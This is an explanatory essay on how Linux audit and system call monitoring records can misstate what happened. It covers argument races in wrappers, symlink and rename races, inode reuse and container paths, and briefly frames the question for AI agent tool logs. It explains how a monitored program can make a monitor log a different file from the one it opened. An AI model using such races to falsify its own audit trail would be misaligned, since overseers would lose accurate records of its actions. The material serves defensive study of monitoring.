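# How system call audit records can differ from what happened, and whether AI agent tool logs share the problem

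## What a system call audit record says and where it is made

An operating system's audit trail is a log of what programs on a computer did or tried to do, including which files they opened, which other programs they started and which settings they changed. Administrators use it to find violations of a security policy and to reconstruct incidents, and several security certifications require one. On Linux, the audit trail usually comes from the Linux Audit system. Many of its entries come from system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system kernel. Each entry in an audit trail, called an audit record, gives the subject, operation, arguments and outcome of one event.

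AI agents leave logs with a similar structure. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. A tool gateway (a proxy between the agent and its tools) can forward and log each call. How far these logs share the weaknesses of system call audit logs depends on what causes those weaknesses, and many come from how the kernel assembles a single record.

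### Programs, the kernel and system calls

A process is a running program with its own memory. It has no direct access to the disk or the network card. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, controls the hardware, so a process that needs a file has to make a system call. The process puts a number for the operation in one processor register and the arguments in others, then executes an instruction that transfers control to the kernel. When the kernel finishes, it puts a result in a register and lets the process continue.

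A register holds one number of fixed size. That is enough for an argument such as a set of flags, which the program passes by value. A pathname is too long, so the program keeps the text in its own memory and passes the address where it begins, called a pointer argument. According to the Linux manual page *open(2)*, the call that opens a file takes a pointer to the pathname and flags that request reading, writing or both. A third argument, the mode, matters only when the call may create a file. If the open succeeds, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that the process uses instead of the name for every later read or write.

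A monitor that copies the registers therefore gets a flag's value but only the memory address of a name. To get the name, it must either read the program's memory or wait for the kernel to copy the name and then use that copy.

### The path of one open

For example, the command `cat /etc/ssh/sshd_config` prints the configuration file of the SSH remote login server. To read the file, `cat` calls `open` with the memory address of that pathname and the flag for reading. The steps after that follow a fixed order, and a monitor can observe the operation at several points along the way. The point where it does so is called its hook.

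The earliest place to intercept a system call is in a user-space supervisor, a separate process (such as a debugger) that uses the Linux facility ptrace to stop the program whenever it makes a system call. In the Linux kernel's *entry-common.h*, which contains the shared code for system call entry, ptrace runs first, followed by seccomp (a filter that can reject calls), the tracepoint (a fixed spot in the kernel where tracing tools attach), and finally audit. Because audit runs last, it records the altered call if a supervisor changes a call while the program is stopped. A call that ptrace or seccomp rejects never reaches the audit step, so an ordinary audit rule produces no system call record of the attempt, though seccomp has some logging of its own.

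The Linux kernel documentation's *Entry/exit handling for exceptions, interrupts, syscalls and KVM* describes all of these as running before the kernel invokes the function that does the requested work. A system call wrapper is a monitor around this boundary that reads arguments before or after the kernel acts on them. At entry, the pathname is still just text in the program's memory.

Next the kernel copies the pathname into its own memory and looks it up, directory by directory, until it finds an inode, the file system's internal identity for the file. According to Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) in *Linux Security Modules*, when a program opens a file the kernel then checks for errors, checks the ordinary permissions on owner and mode, and reaches an LSM (Linux Security Modules) hook. At this hook, just before the access, the kernel calls a function in a security module such as SELinux,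 which can still refuse. A monitor there works with the kernel's own object instead of a string that a program supplied. *Linux Security Module Framework* (2002) argues for placing the hook between the system call interface and the device interface, because intercepting system calls is prone to races between checking a value and using it, and at the device interface the kernel has already discarded the pathname.

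Recording in the middle of a system call also leaves a gap. Wright and colleagues kept the design simple by making most hooks restrictive. The kernel calls the module at these hooks only when it is about to grant access, so it skips the call if the ordinary permission check has already failed.

When a system call exits, the kernel runs audit first, then the tracepoint, then ptrace. No observer has the call's result before this stage.

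### A denied read, field by field

Red Hat's *Auditing the system* prints the log of exactly this command, run by a user who lacked permission. An administrator had set a rule to watch the file for reads, writes, execution and attribute changes, and to tag every match with the key "sshd_config". The resulting event has four records, which share a time stamp and the serial number 24287. Here they are with many fields left out:

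```
SYSCALL    syscall=2 success=no exit=-13
           a0=7fffd19c5592 a1=0 a2=7fffd19c4b50 a3=a
           pid=3538 auid=1000 ... exe="/bin/cat" ... key="sshd_config"
CWD        cwd="/home/shadowman"
PATH       name="/etc/ssh/sshd_config" inode=409248
           ... mode=0100600 ouid=0
PROCTITLE  636174002F6574632F7373682F737368645F636F6E666967
```

In the SYSCALL record, `syscall=2` stands for `open` on 64-bit x86 machines. The time stamp counts seconds from the start of 1970 and corresponds to 28 March 2013, a little after 14:36 UTC. The subject is process 3538, which was running `/bin/cat` from a terminal under user ID 1000. The `auid` field is the audit user ID, which the system assigns at login and which stays the same if the user later switches accounts with `su`. That makes it the best lead to the person responsible, although it identifies a login account rather than a person.

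The four argument fields give little information about the call. `a0` is the pointer argument, so it gives only the address in `cat`'s memory where the pathname began. The kernel reclaimed that memory when `cat` exited, so the address can't be used to recover the pathname. `a1=0` is the flags argument, here a request to read. SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit* notes, for a similar record, that `open` uses its mode argument only when it may create a file, and that it has no fourth argument. The audit code records four register values for every system call, however many the call needs, so `a2` and `a3` are whatever happened to be in those registers.

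The SYSCALL record does contain the string "sshd_config" in its `key` field, but this is the administrator's label for the rule and is easy to misread. If the administrator had typed "misc", the record would contain "misc" instead and would not indicate which file was involved.

The `success` and `exit` fields give the outcome. Here, `success=no` and `exit=-13`, the error code for "permission denied", mean that `cat` requested the file and did not get it. The event is evidence only of an attempt, so counting events with this key as reads of the file would give one too many. In SUSE's example, the program `less` opens a log file, and the record has `success=yes` and `exit=4`, where 4 is the new file descriptor. This means only that the open succeeded. Reading the file takes further system calls on descriptor 4, but the audit code checks the flags of the open to decide whether it matches a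 watch for reading. The event does not include how many bytes `less` went on to read, if any.

The PATH record gives the file's name. SUSE warns that this is the pathname string exactly as the program passed it, so a relative name has to be joined by hand to the directory in the CWD record (the process's current working directory). In Red Hat's example the path begins at the root, so CWD is not needed. The rest of PATH describes the file that the kernel found under that name: inode 409248, owned by root (user 0), with a mode that lets only the owner read or write it. The ordinary permission check therefore refused user ID 1000. According to Wright and colleagues, that check comes before the LSM hook for access to the file, so a monitor relying only on the hook would have had no trace of this attempt.

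The PROCTITLE record holds the full command line in hexadecimal. Red Hat says this encoding keeps users from influencing the program that parses the log. The hexadecimal here decodes to `cat /etc/ssh/sshd_config`, with a zero byte between the two words.

### One event, several moments

A shared time stamp makes the four records look like a snapshot. The kernel in fact gathers their contents at different stages of the call and writes them out at the end, if a rule matches. The code that does so is in Faith's *auditsc.c*, and it can be laid against the places where other monitors sit:

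| Stage of the call | Who can observe it | What the audit event takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Program stopped at entry | User-space supervisor, through ptrace | Nothing |
| Rest of system call entry | seccomp, tracepoint, audit | Time stamp, call number, `a0` to `a3` |
| Kernel copies the pathname | Audit | `name`, working directory |
| Kernel looks the name up | Audit | Inode, device, owner, mode, the file's security label |
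| Just before access | LSM hook | Nothing in these four records |
| System call exit | Audit, tracepoint, ptrace | `success`, `exit`, process and user IDs, command line |

So `a0` and `name` are captured at different moments, although they seem to show the same argument. The time stamp records when the call started, while `success` records how it ended, which can be much later if the call is slow.

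For `name`, the audit code keeps a reference to the copy of the pathname that the kernel made for its own use, so the record holds the pathname the kernel used. Faith credits this idea to Stephen Tweedie. If a wrapper makes a separate copy at entry, that copy might not match the kernel's. The command line is weaker evidence because the kernel reads it from the process's own memory when it writes the record, unless it has saved a copy from an earlier record. The kernel also takes at most 128 bytes, so the end of a longer command is lost.

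### What a reader concludes, and how the conclusion fails

Investigators read an audit record to infer who did what to which object, with what result and for what purpose, rather than for its register values. For example, an investigator might conclude that the user of account 1000 tried to read the SSH server's configuration, that the kernel refused, and that the user presumably had a reason for trying. This inference can fail in three ways.

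An audit record can be wrong about a system call's argument or the object it acted on. A monitor may copy a pathname, and the kernel may then fetch a different one from the same address because the two copies happen at different times. Or the recorded pathname may be correct but now refer to another file, since a pathname is only a way to look up an inode. In either case, the record is complete and well formed but describes something that did not happen.

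An event can also leave no record. Some effects do not pass through any call that the log covers. A more ordinary cause is that Audit logs only what its rules select. The rule in Red Hat's example selects one file, so it would have produced no record if the same user had read another file in the same directory. Records can also be lost under load, because the kernel holds audit messages in a queue of limited length. SUSE describes a status command that shows how many messages have been lost. By default, an overflow produces a warning in the system log and the machine keeps running, but an administrator can set it to halt instead. The absence of a record is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened, unless the reader knows the rules and the number of lost messages.

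The remaining failure is that the records can be correct in every field and still not show the purpose of the call. The denied read could have come from an administrator who forgot to switch to the root account, a script with a mistake in it, a student looking around, or an intruder trying to learn how the server authenticates its users. Nothing in the four records distinguishes these cases. Red Hat describes one field of the PATH record, `nametype`, as recording the "intent" of an operation, but its possible values in the kernel code are terms like NORMAL, PARENT, CREATE and DELETE, which give the role a pathname plays in the call, not what the person wanted.

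*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the work of an expert panel for the US Air Force, set a standard for mechanisms of this kind. It described a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what is authorized. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be analyzed and tested completely. Anderson showed that a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III supervisor, fell short. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, but the machine suspended that check while most of the supervisor ran, including when it did input and output on a program's behalf. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor would have made the monitor far too large to verify, because the supervisor and its supporting software came to 200,000 to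 300,000 instructions. An audit logger is not a reference monitor, because it does not block operations, but the requirements apply to it fairly directly. If an operation can bypass the logger, the operation's effects will go unrecorded, and if a program can change what the logger reads, that program can falsify its own record. Anderson's access matrix lists the types of access, such as READ and WRITE, that each subject has to each object, but not the purpose of the access.

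## How an argument can change between being recorded and being used

A system call wrapper and the kernel copy a pathname from the program's memory at different times, so the log can contain a name that the kernel never used.

People who built sandboxes worked out much of this problem. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes several rounds of work on Janus, a tool that confines an untrusted application by checking its system calls. A module in the Linux kernel intercepts each sensitive call, puts the calling process to sleep and notifies an ordinary process outside the kernel. That process compares the details of the call with a policy file and returns "allow" or "deny". If the result is "allow", the kernel resumes the call where it had stopped. Time therefore passes between checking a call, such as one to open a file, and carrying it out.

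### The race step by step

In Garfinkel's example, the policy lets an application read only `/tmp/foo`. The sequence below adapts the example to a wrapper that also logs what it reads. The application has two threads, separate strands of execution that share memory. `/etc/shadow` holds the system's password hashes.

1. Thread A stores the text `/tmp/foo` in memory and calls `open` with the address of that text.
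2. The wrapper intercepts the call, copies `/tmp/foo` from the address, approves it and keeps the copy for the log.
3. Thread B writes `/etc/shadow` at the same address.
4. The kernel continues the call, copies the text from the address, gets `/etc/shadow` and opens that file.
5. The kernel returns a file descriptor, and the wrapper logs a successful open of `/tmp/foo`.

The wrapper and the kernel each copied what was in memory at the time, so the log entry has the right process, call and result but the wrong file name. The race lets the program bypass the wrapper's policy and makes the wrapper's log inaccurate. It doesn't give the program access to files that its user couldn't open, because the kernel runs its ordinary permission check on its own copy of the name.

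Garfinkel calls this an argument race. Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) calls it a syntactic race, because the argument's literal value changes.

### Why registers are safe and pointers are not

This kind of race doesn't affect the flags of the same `open` call. They are passed in a register, which the kernel saves immediately on entry. After that, Garfinkel explains, other programs can change the saved values only through ptrace or a similar tracing interface. Watson calls such values direct arguments, and the wrapper and the kernel both use the same saved copy.

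A pointer is a direct argument, so a monitor can trust the address. In the denied read of the SSH configuration file, `a0` was certainly the address that `cat` passed. Watson calls the text at that address an indirect argument, and the kernel fetches it later, when the code for that call needs it.

The kernel could avoid the delay if its entry code copied every argument in full at the start. But the code would need the layout of each call's arguments, and Watson points out that this information is spread over many layers of the kernel. For `open`, the code would have to copy only one string, but `execve`, the call that starts a program, takes a pathname, a list of pointers to the command-line arguments and another list for the environment variables. To record the whole command line, a monitor has to follow pointers to other pointers, and another thread can change any of those pointers or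 the text they lead to. OpenBSD later listed calls of this kind among the problems of Systrace, a call-checking system that it used to ship.

### Shared memory as a precondition

Thread A is waiting inside the kernel during step 3, so something else with write access to the same memory must rewrite the argument. This can be a second thread, another process that shares the memory, or a debugger. According to Garfinkel, an argument race cannot happen without one of these. The race can happen even on a machine with one processor, if it switches threads between the two copies.

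Memory can also behave as if it were shared when a process maps a file into it and marks the mapping private. Garfinkel notes that changes to the file may still appear in the mapping until the process writes to that area and gets its own copy.

Garfinkel wrote in 2003 that relatively few Linux applications used multiple threads, and Janus did not support those that did. Web browsers, servers and many language runtimes now use threads routinely, so a monitor that treated every multithreaded program as suspicious would flag much of the software on an ordinary machine.

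This is one reason why logging is harder than sandboxing. Garfinkel says the races that let programs get around a sandbox can also mislead an intrusion detection system, a tool that watches system calls for signs of an attack. A sandbox can refuse calls that make other calls hard to interpret, including those that set up shared memory, but a tool that only observes can't.

### Checking, auditing and replacing

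Watson examined three systems for building wrappers: the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK), Systrace and CerbNG. Some flaws were plain locking mistakes inside a wrapper. The rest came from the combination of a wrapper and a kernel that did not coordinate, and Watson named the most common ones after what the wrapper was doing with its copy of the argument. Three of the sample wrappers that came with GSWTK serve as examples:

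| Race | Sample wrapper | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time of check to time of use | `dbexec` allows programs to run if their pathnames are in a database | The kernel runs a program that the wrapper did not approve |
| Time of audit to time of use | `conwatch` tracks the network connections of each process | The log holds an address or port that the process did not use |
| Time of replacement to time of use | `dbsynthetic` substitutes other pathnames to keep a program inside a sandbox | The kernel uses a pathname that the wrapper meant to replace |

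Check-to-use races were well known by then. Watson was not aware of any earlier research on the audit and replacement kinds.

Logging can come after the kernel uses an argument, although the name "time of audit to time of use" suggests the opposite order. `conwatch` reads the address after the kernel has finished with the call, a natural choice because the log has to include the call's result. By then the kernel is no longer using the text in the program's memory, and another thread may have overwritten it. The record can be wrong whenever the monitor and the kernel read the memory at different times, whichever reads it first.

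Watson also distinguishes between syntactic and semantic races. In a semantic race, the argument stays the same while the thing it refers to changes. Garfinkel gives an example with sockets, the endpoints programs use to communicate over a network. Suppose a policy allows a program to attach only TCP sockets to port 80, and descriptor 7 is a TCP socket. Thread A asks to attach descriptor 7, and the monitor approves. Thread B then closes descriptor 7 and reuses the number for a UDP socket, which follows a different network protocol. The kernel attaches the UDP socket to port 80. The register held the number 7 throughout, so the monitor and the kernel both had the correct value, but a log entry saying "TCP socket, port 80" would be false. Registers protect an argument only against syntactic races, in which the value itself changes. Pathnames are also vulnerable to semantic races, because symbolic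 links and directories can change while the name stays the same.

### What Watson found

Watson first confirmed the races by experiment on some of the GSWTK wrappers and then inspected the others. Of the 23 available for Unix or for all platforms, 16 had at least one flaw.

The wrappers without a flaw fit the explanation above, because none of them has to read a pointer argument. One counts system calls, one denies all privileged operations, and one detects intrusions from the sequence of calls. They rely on the system call number or on the kernel's own data about a process's privileges.

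The figure of 16 in 23 comes from demonstration wrappers in a single toolkit, which Watson ran on a version of FreeBSD that is now long out of date. The count shows how easily competent programmers made this mistake, but it doesn't measure how many records in anyone's log were false.

Sudo lets authorized users run commands with another user's rights, often those of the root account. A prerelease version had a mode that used Systrace to log every command started from a Sudo session. An administrator would consult this log to find out what a privileged user had done, but Watson made it record command lines that differed from the ones that ran. A logging rule that came with CerbNG had the same fault.

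Many people trusted this design because it resembles the reference monitor in Anderson's 1972 study, a comparison made in *Concurrency and security*, a set of lecture slides (Watson, 2014). According to the slides, almost all commercial antivirus systems used wrappers. A wrapper inside the kernel appears to meet all three of Anderson's requirements: programs can't tamper with its memory, every system call passes through it, and its code is small enough to test. The familiar diagram, which shows the wrapper as a layer between programs and the kernel, also looks like a reference monitor, but it has no time axis and so doesn't show that the wrapper and the kernel read the arguments separately.

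### Why a false record is worse than a missing one

Suppose a program opens `/etc/shadow`, gets descriptor 4, and reads from it several times. If the log has no record of the open, an investigator can see that the file's name is missing and look for it elsewhere. But if a race causes the log to record the name as `/tmp/foo`, the reads all seem to come from that file. A search of the log for `/etc/shadow` finds nothing, and the investigator has no reason to keep looking. Any later conclusion about what the program did with the data is then based on the wrong file.

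Monitoring tools can also detect many missing records. Linux Audit counts the messages that it loses. An administrator can set Falco, an open-source security monitor, to log a critical message, raise an alert or exit when its buffer fills up and it drops events, as Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events* explains. No comparable counter exists for false arguments, because a monitor that copied the wrong text has no sign of the error.

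Testing for lost records doesn't reveal false ones. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured losses by running a known number of operations, such as 50,000 process creations, and comparing it with the number of events logged. A record with a false argument still counts as one event, so a monitor could lose nothing in such a test and still be vulnerable to argument races.

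Missing records may well do more damage to a log overall than argument races, because monitors drop events under ordinary heavy load, while someone usually has to cause a race deliberately. But that person is likely to be the one under investigation, and the false entry is likely to concern the file or program that matters most.

Aqua Security acknowledges that this problem affects a current tool, its security monitor Tracee. Tracee uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small verified programs inside the kernel. *Tracee's Security Model* describes a case in which Tracee reports that a program started `/bin/ls`, which lists files, when the kernel actually started `/bin/bash`, a shell that can run any command. Aqua Security says users who rely only on system call events should document this risk.

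The same document says elsewhere that Tracee captures events in the kernel before user programs can manipulate them. This is true of the fact that a call took place, but not of a pathname that Tracee reads from the program's memory, so a reader who relied on this claim alone would trust the log too much.

### How many system calls are exposed

A monitor that runs inside the kernel can still have this problem. An eBPF program attached to the entry of a system call reads arguments from the monitored program's memory, as an older wrapper would. According to Houssel and colleagues, the problem affects any monitor that hooks system call entry and reads arguments through pointers, whereas an LSM hook runs after the kernel has copied the arguments.

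Houssel and colleagues counted the calls in Linux 6.14 that take at least one pointer to program memory. They also counted how many such calls appear in the attack signatures of Falco and Tracee, the rules these tools use to recognize suspicious behavior.

| Set of system calls | Total | With a pointer to program memory | Of these, pointing to a filename or file handle | Of these, pointing to a socket address |
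|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Linux 6.14 | 407 | 282 (69%) | 96 | 8 |
| Falco signatures | 41 | 30 (73%) | 20 | 5 |
| Tracee signatures | 19 | 14 (74%) | 9 | 1 |

The three rows have similar percentages of calls with any pointer, but they differ more in the last two columns. About a quarter of all Linux system calls take a pointer to a file's name or handle or to a socket address, compared with 25 of the 41 calls in Falco's signatures and 10 of the 19 in Tracee's. So the calls these rules depend on are more likely than average to have an exposed argument that identifies the object. Most of the other pointers are to data buffers or option structures, which security monitors rarely record.

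None of these numbers measures how often records are false, because a call counts as exposed based on the type of its arguments, regardless of what a particular monitor does with them. For a record to be false, the monitor must log the argument and make its own copy from program memory, and something else with write access to that memory must change it between the monitor's copy and the kernel's. Houssel and colleagues measured the overhead of monitoring tools and the events those tools lost, but did not count records with false arguments.

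Calls such as `open` are among the 96 with file-related pointers, but the race in the timeline above does not affect the `name` field in a Linux Audit record, because that field comes from the kernel's own copy of the pathname. The count also includes pointers to space that the kernel fills in. For example, `accept`, which takes an incoming network connection, has a pointer to where the kernel will write the other machine's address. A monitor can still read a changed value there, but only if it reads after the kernel has written the address.

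Falco's own defenses also reduce its exposure. *Disable support for syscall enter events* (2024), a design proposal for Falco, lists five calls protected against these races: `connect` and four calls that open or create files. All five are among the 30 exposed calls in Falco's signatures, so the other 25 lacked this protection at the time.

The proposal also shows that protecting against false records can make a monitor's records less complete. Falco used to produce one event when a call entered the kernel and another when it left. The entry events helped against races, but they doubled the number of events, and Falco dropped events when it couldn't keep up. In a test that traced most of the calls made by a busy database server, Falco's code ran in the kernel for about 146 seconds, roughly half of it to handle entry events. Falco removed entry events from its pipeline in version 0.42, although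 it still monitors a few of them internally because of the races.

### The limits of seccomp user notification

Seccomp, the Linux kernel's system call filter, normally decides from the call number and register values alone, and it can't follow a pointer. Since Linux 5.0, it has also offered user notification, which can hand a call to a separate supervisor process and so seems well suited to logging or checking calls. The kernel suspends the thread that made the call, known as the target. The supervisor can then read the target's memory, including the pathname, with no time limit on its decision.

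The supervisor can do the work itself and send back a result, in which case the kernel never executes the original call. Since Linux 5.5, it can also let the original call continue, and the kernel then executes it with whatever is in the target's memory at that moment. Only the calling thread is blocked, so another thread may have changed the pathname since the supervisor read it. Garfinkel described the same race in Janus more than fifteen years before Linux gained this interface.

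A supervisor can also misread an argument without an attack. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes a target that calls `mount` to attach a file system. After the supervisor receives the notification, but before it reads the pathname, a signal (an interruption that the operating system delivers to a process) makes the target abandon the call. The target then reuses the memory that held the pathname, so the supervisor reads arbitrary bytes. A logger in the same position would record those bytes as a pathname. To prevent this, the supervisor must check after each read, before using the result, that the target is still waiting in the same call.

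Signals can also inflate the number of records. Under some settings, the kernel restarts a call after a signal interrupts it, and the supervisor gets a new notification each time. A log with one entry per notification would then show several calls where the program made only one.

Some sandboxes avoid the second reading. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox for code that AI agents run. When its supervisor handles a network call such as `connect`, it copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself instead of letting the original call continue.

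Linux man-pages stresses that user notification cannot implement a security policy. A supervisor should let a call continue only if it is sure that the kernel or another security mechanism would block the call if its arguments became unsafe. That condition protects the system, but it doesn't ensure that the log is accurate. A program may have permission to open both the file named in the arguments the supervisor read and the file that replaced it. The kernel then won't block the call, and the log will name the wrong file.

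## Why a recorded pathname may not identify the file

Syntactic races don't affect the `name` field in a Linux Audit record, but an accurate pathname can still lead an investigator to the wrong file. One cause is semantic races, which are possible because of how the kernel looks up names.

### From a name to an inode

Pathname resolution is the process by which the kernel turns a name into a file. The Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* divides it into three steps:

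1. The kernel picks a starting directory. If the pathname begins with `/`, it starts at the process's root directory. This is usually the top of the machine's whole file tree, but the `chroot` call can give a process a different root, which its children inherit. Any other pathname starts at the working directory or, with calls such as `openat`, at a directory that the program has already opened.
2. The kernel takes the parts between the slashes one at a time and looks each one up in the directory it has reached. If it finds a directory, it moves into it. If it finds a symbolic link, which is a small file containing another pathname, it resolves that pathname first. It follows at most 40 links for one pathname. The part `..` leads to the parent directory.
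3. The kernel looks up the last part in the same way, except that it need not be a directory and need not exist yet. Some calls follow a symbolic link in this position and others don't: `stat` reports on the file that the link points to, and `lstat` reports on the link itself.

Mounting a file system on a directory makes the directory's name refer to the top of the mounted file system instead of the original directory. A process can also have its own set of mounts, called a mount namespace, so two processes can follow the same pathname to different disks.

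The inode a pathname resolves to therefore depends on the text and on several things as they stand at the moment of the lookup: the process's root directory, starting directory and mounts, and every directory and link along the way.

### A worked example

Suppose a program prints a company's monthly summary. Its working directory, `/srv/reports`, holds a directory for each month and a symbolic link, `current`, to the month in use. On 1 December, the program opens `current/summary.txt` while a scheduled job is changing the link from `november` to `december`. A monitor reads the pathname when the call enters the kernel, does its own lookup to find the file, and logs the full path.

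| Moment | String | Working directory | Inode the string leads to | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads the string and looks it up | `current/summary.txt` | `/srv/reports` | 5101 (November) | `/srv/reports/november/summary.txt` |
| Job changes the link to `december` | `current/summary.txt` | `/srv/reports` | 5202 (December) | No change |
| Kernel looks up the string and opens the file | `current/summary.txt` | `/srv/reports` | 5202 (December) | No change |
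| Call returns descriptor 4 | `current/summary.txt` | `/srv/reports` | 5202 (December) | Monitor adds "success" |
| Investigator repeats the lookup in January | `current/summary.txt` | `/srv/reports` | 5303 (January) | Still a successful open of November's file |

Although there was no attack and the monitor copied the pathname correctly, the log records that the program opened November's summary when it actually opened December's. A log containing only the pathname would be accurate, but an investigator who looked up that pathname in January would reach a third file. A Linux Audit event would record the same pathname with inode 5202, because the audit code takes the inode from the kernel's lookup.

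### Links, renamed directories and shared working directories

Garfinkel found the same race in Janus, where another process could replace a symbolic link between Janus's check and the kernel's open. Many tools tried to prevent this by working out the canonical path, which is the full path from the root with every link and `..` resolved. The race remains because, after the tool has resolved the path, another process with the right permissions can replace the file with a link, or replace a directory higher up. Linux has a flag that makes `open` fail if the last part of the pathname is a link, but it doesn't cover the earlier parts.

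Renaming a directory can have the same effect without any link. A process's working directory is a reference to an inode, so it still refers to the same directory after that directory is moved. In Garfinkel's example, a process whose working directory is `/tmp/foo/bar` asks to open `../../etc/shadow`. Janus resolves this to `/tmp/etc/shadow` and allows the call. A second process then moves `bar` to `/tmp/bar`. Now `../..` leads to the root, so the kernel opens `/etc/shadow`.

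Threads on Linux can also share a working directory. If one thread asks to open `shadow` while the working directory is `/tmp`, and another changes it to `/etc` before the kernel resolves the name, the kernel opens `/etc/shadow`. Garfinkel classes this race separately because it changes the process's own state rather than the file system. The race can also have a small effect on Linux Audit, which records the working directory slightly before the inode. If another thread changes the directory in between, joining the CWD record to a relative `name` gives the wrong path, although the inode is right.

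Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, gave a rule for when a pathname is open to such changes. Let w(I, o) be true if an untrusted user can alter the object o, or what its name leads to, during the interval I. For a file f inside directories d1 to dn, they proved that

w(I, d1/d2/…/dn/f) = w(I, d1) or w(I, d2) or … or w(I, dn) or w(I, f)

A pathname is changeable if any part of it is. If a part is a symbolic link, each part of the path it contains needs checking too. As a practical test, Bishop and Dilger check that each part has a trusted owner, that users in general can't write to it, and that its group can write to it only if every member is trusted.

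An investigator can apply this test to a name in a log. On an ordinary installation, only root can write to `/`, `/etc` and `/etc/ssh`, so only root could have redirected `/etc/ssh/sshd_config` for a process with the usual root directory and mounts. A name below a directory that many users can write to is less reliable. The test covers only untrusted users, and in the worked example the log was wrong even though the scheduled job was trusted.

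Even a log that includes the link change or rename may not show which file the program opened. Garfinkel notes that calls don't always finish in the order they start. Linux Audit's time stamps show when each call began, so a link change with an earlier time stamp than an open may have taken effect after the open. Bishop and Dilger suggested that analysts could find these races in a log that had an entry for every link the kernel followed. Linux Audit is less detailed, with one PATH record for each path passed to the call, according to Red Hat's *Understanding Audit Log Files*.

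Programmers still struggle with these problems. The abstract of a 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference talk describes repeated file system attacks on runc and other container runtimes, the programs that start containers. It cites three runc vulnerabilities published in November 2025 and concludes that past attempts to fix such flaws in Unix programs have been inadequate.

### Monitors that repeat the kernel's work

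A monitor can identify the wrong file even if nothing changes during the call. Janus at first computed canonical paths in its own process, outside the kernel, and Garfinkel reports that it got some of them wrong. If a program has used `chroot`, its `/` is not the monitor's `/`, and two processes of the same application can have different roots. The path `/proc/self/cwd` leads to the working directory of whichever process looks it up, so a monitor that resolves it gets its own working directory. The monitor also has to account for whether each system call follows a symbolic link in the last component of the path.

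Simplifying a recorded pathname by hand can also change which file it identifies. If `current` is a link to `/archive/december`, the kernel resolves `current/../budget.txt` by following the link and then going to the parent directory, `/archive`, so it opens `/archive/budget.txt`. Shortening the path to `budget.txt` because `..` appears to cancel `current` can therefore identify the wrong file.

Garfinkel changed the Janus kernel module to call the kernel's own code for canonical paths, in the context of the monitored process. The resulting path then reflected that process's root directory and its view of `/proc`, and Janus's policy engine became several hundred lines shorter. This corrected the errors of context but not the race, because the module resolved the name when the call entered the kernel and the kernel resolved it again later.

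### The string, the canonical path and the inode

A monitor can record the pathname the program passed, the canonical path, or the device and inode numbers. Each is useful for a different question.

| Recorded value | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| String | The name that the program used | The file it led to, unless the reader also knows the starting directory, root, mounts and links at the time |
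| Canonical path | A readable location, which makes it easy to search for everything under one directory | The name that the program used, and any sign that a different file later took over the path |
| Device and inode numbers | The file that the kernel reached, under whatever name | Any readable name, and the link to the file once the file system reuses the number |

A canonical path may not be enough to identify a file that has hard links. A hard link is an additional directory entry for an existing inode, with the same standing as the first entry. In an example from Bishop and Dilger, a privileged program checks that a user may write to `/tmp/X` and then opens it. Between the two steps, someone deletes `/tmp/X` and creates a hard link of the same name to `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts. There is no symbolic link to resolve, so the canonical path is still `/tmp/X`. That path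 is correct, but only the inode number shows that the program opened `/etc/passwd`.

Renaming a file within one file system changes its path but not its inode. To find the file behind a PATH record, Red Hat suggests `find / -inum 409248 -print`, which searches for names with that inode number. This gives the file's current name, which may differ from its name at the time of the event. The command also searches every mounted file system, but inode numbers are unique only within one, so the investigator has to compare the device too. The event has `dev=fd:00`, which Red Hat interprets as the device `/dev/fd/0`. The field actually holds two hexadecimal numbers, 253 and 0 in decimal, which the running kernel uses to identify a particular disk volume. The same volume may have different numbers after a restart.

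Sometimes a file's path stays the same but its inode changes. The `passwd` program that Bishop and Dilger describe writes an updated copy of the password file under a temporary name and then renames the copy to replace the original, so the path now refers to a new inode. Many text editors save files this way. An investigator who searches for an inode from last month's log may therefore find nothing, even though a file with the recorded name still exists.

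Deleting a file removes its name, but the file remains as long as any process has it open. The program in the worked example could keep reading December's summary through descriptor 4 after someone deleted it. Bishop and Dilger compare a pathname to an indirect pointer, which another process can redirect, and a descriptor to a direct one. If the log correctly identifies the file when the program opens it, later reads through the same descriptor are from that file, whatever happens to its name.

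Once a file's last name has been removed and its last descriptor closed, the file system can reuse its inode number for a new file. A search by inode number then returns the unrelated file without warning. If the file system stores creation times, a creation time later than the audit record shows that the number was reused.

Some monitors avoid relying on the inode number. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks the files that AI agents' processes use, can attach its marker to the kernel's inode object, the structure in memory that represents the file. The marker lasts as long as the object, so a new file with a recycled number would not inherit it. But the kernel can discard the object when nothing is using the file and build another later, so the marker can be lost while the file still exists.

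CamFlow builds a provenance graph, which links processes, files and connections according to which ones read, wrote or created others. Files, inodes and paths each get their own nodes, so the graph can show that one inode had two names, or that one name led first to one inode and then to another. The separate nodes also make the graph larger. In a test by Houssel and colleagues that wrote 50,000 files, the graph had 192,000 nodes even though CamFlow lost about 96% of the events.

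### One path in several containers

A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own view of resources such as the file system. Chen, Irshad and colleagues (2021), in *CLARION*, print an audit event from inside one. In it, `cat` successfully opens a file, and the relevant fields are:

```
CWD    cwd="/"
PATH   name="/etc/passwd" inode=67535 dev=00:2e
```

The file belonged to the container, though the event looks like a read of the host's account list. With Docker, a widely used container system, the file's path on the host would begin with `/var/lib/docker/overlay2/`, followed by a directory specific to that container. The CWD record doesn't help, because the working directory is also relative to the container's root. The event has no field for the root directory or the mount namespace.

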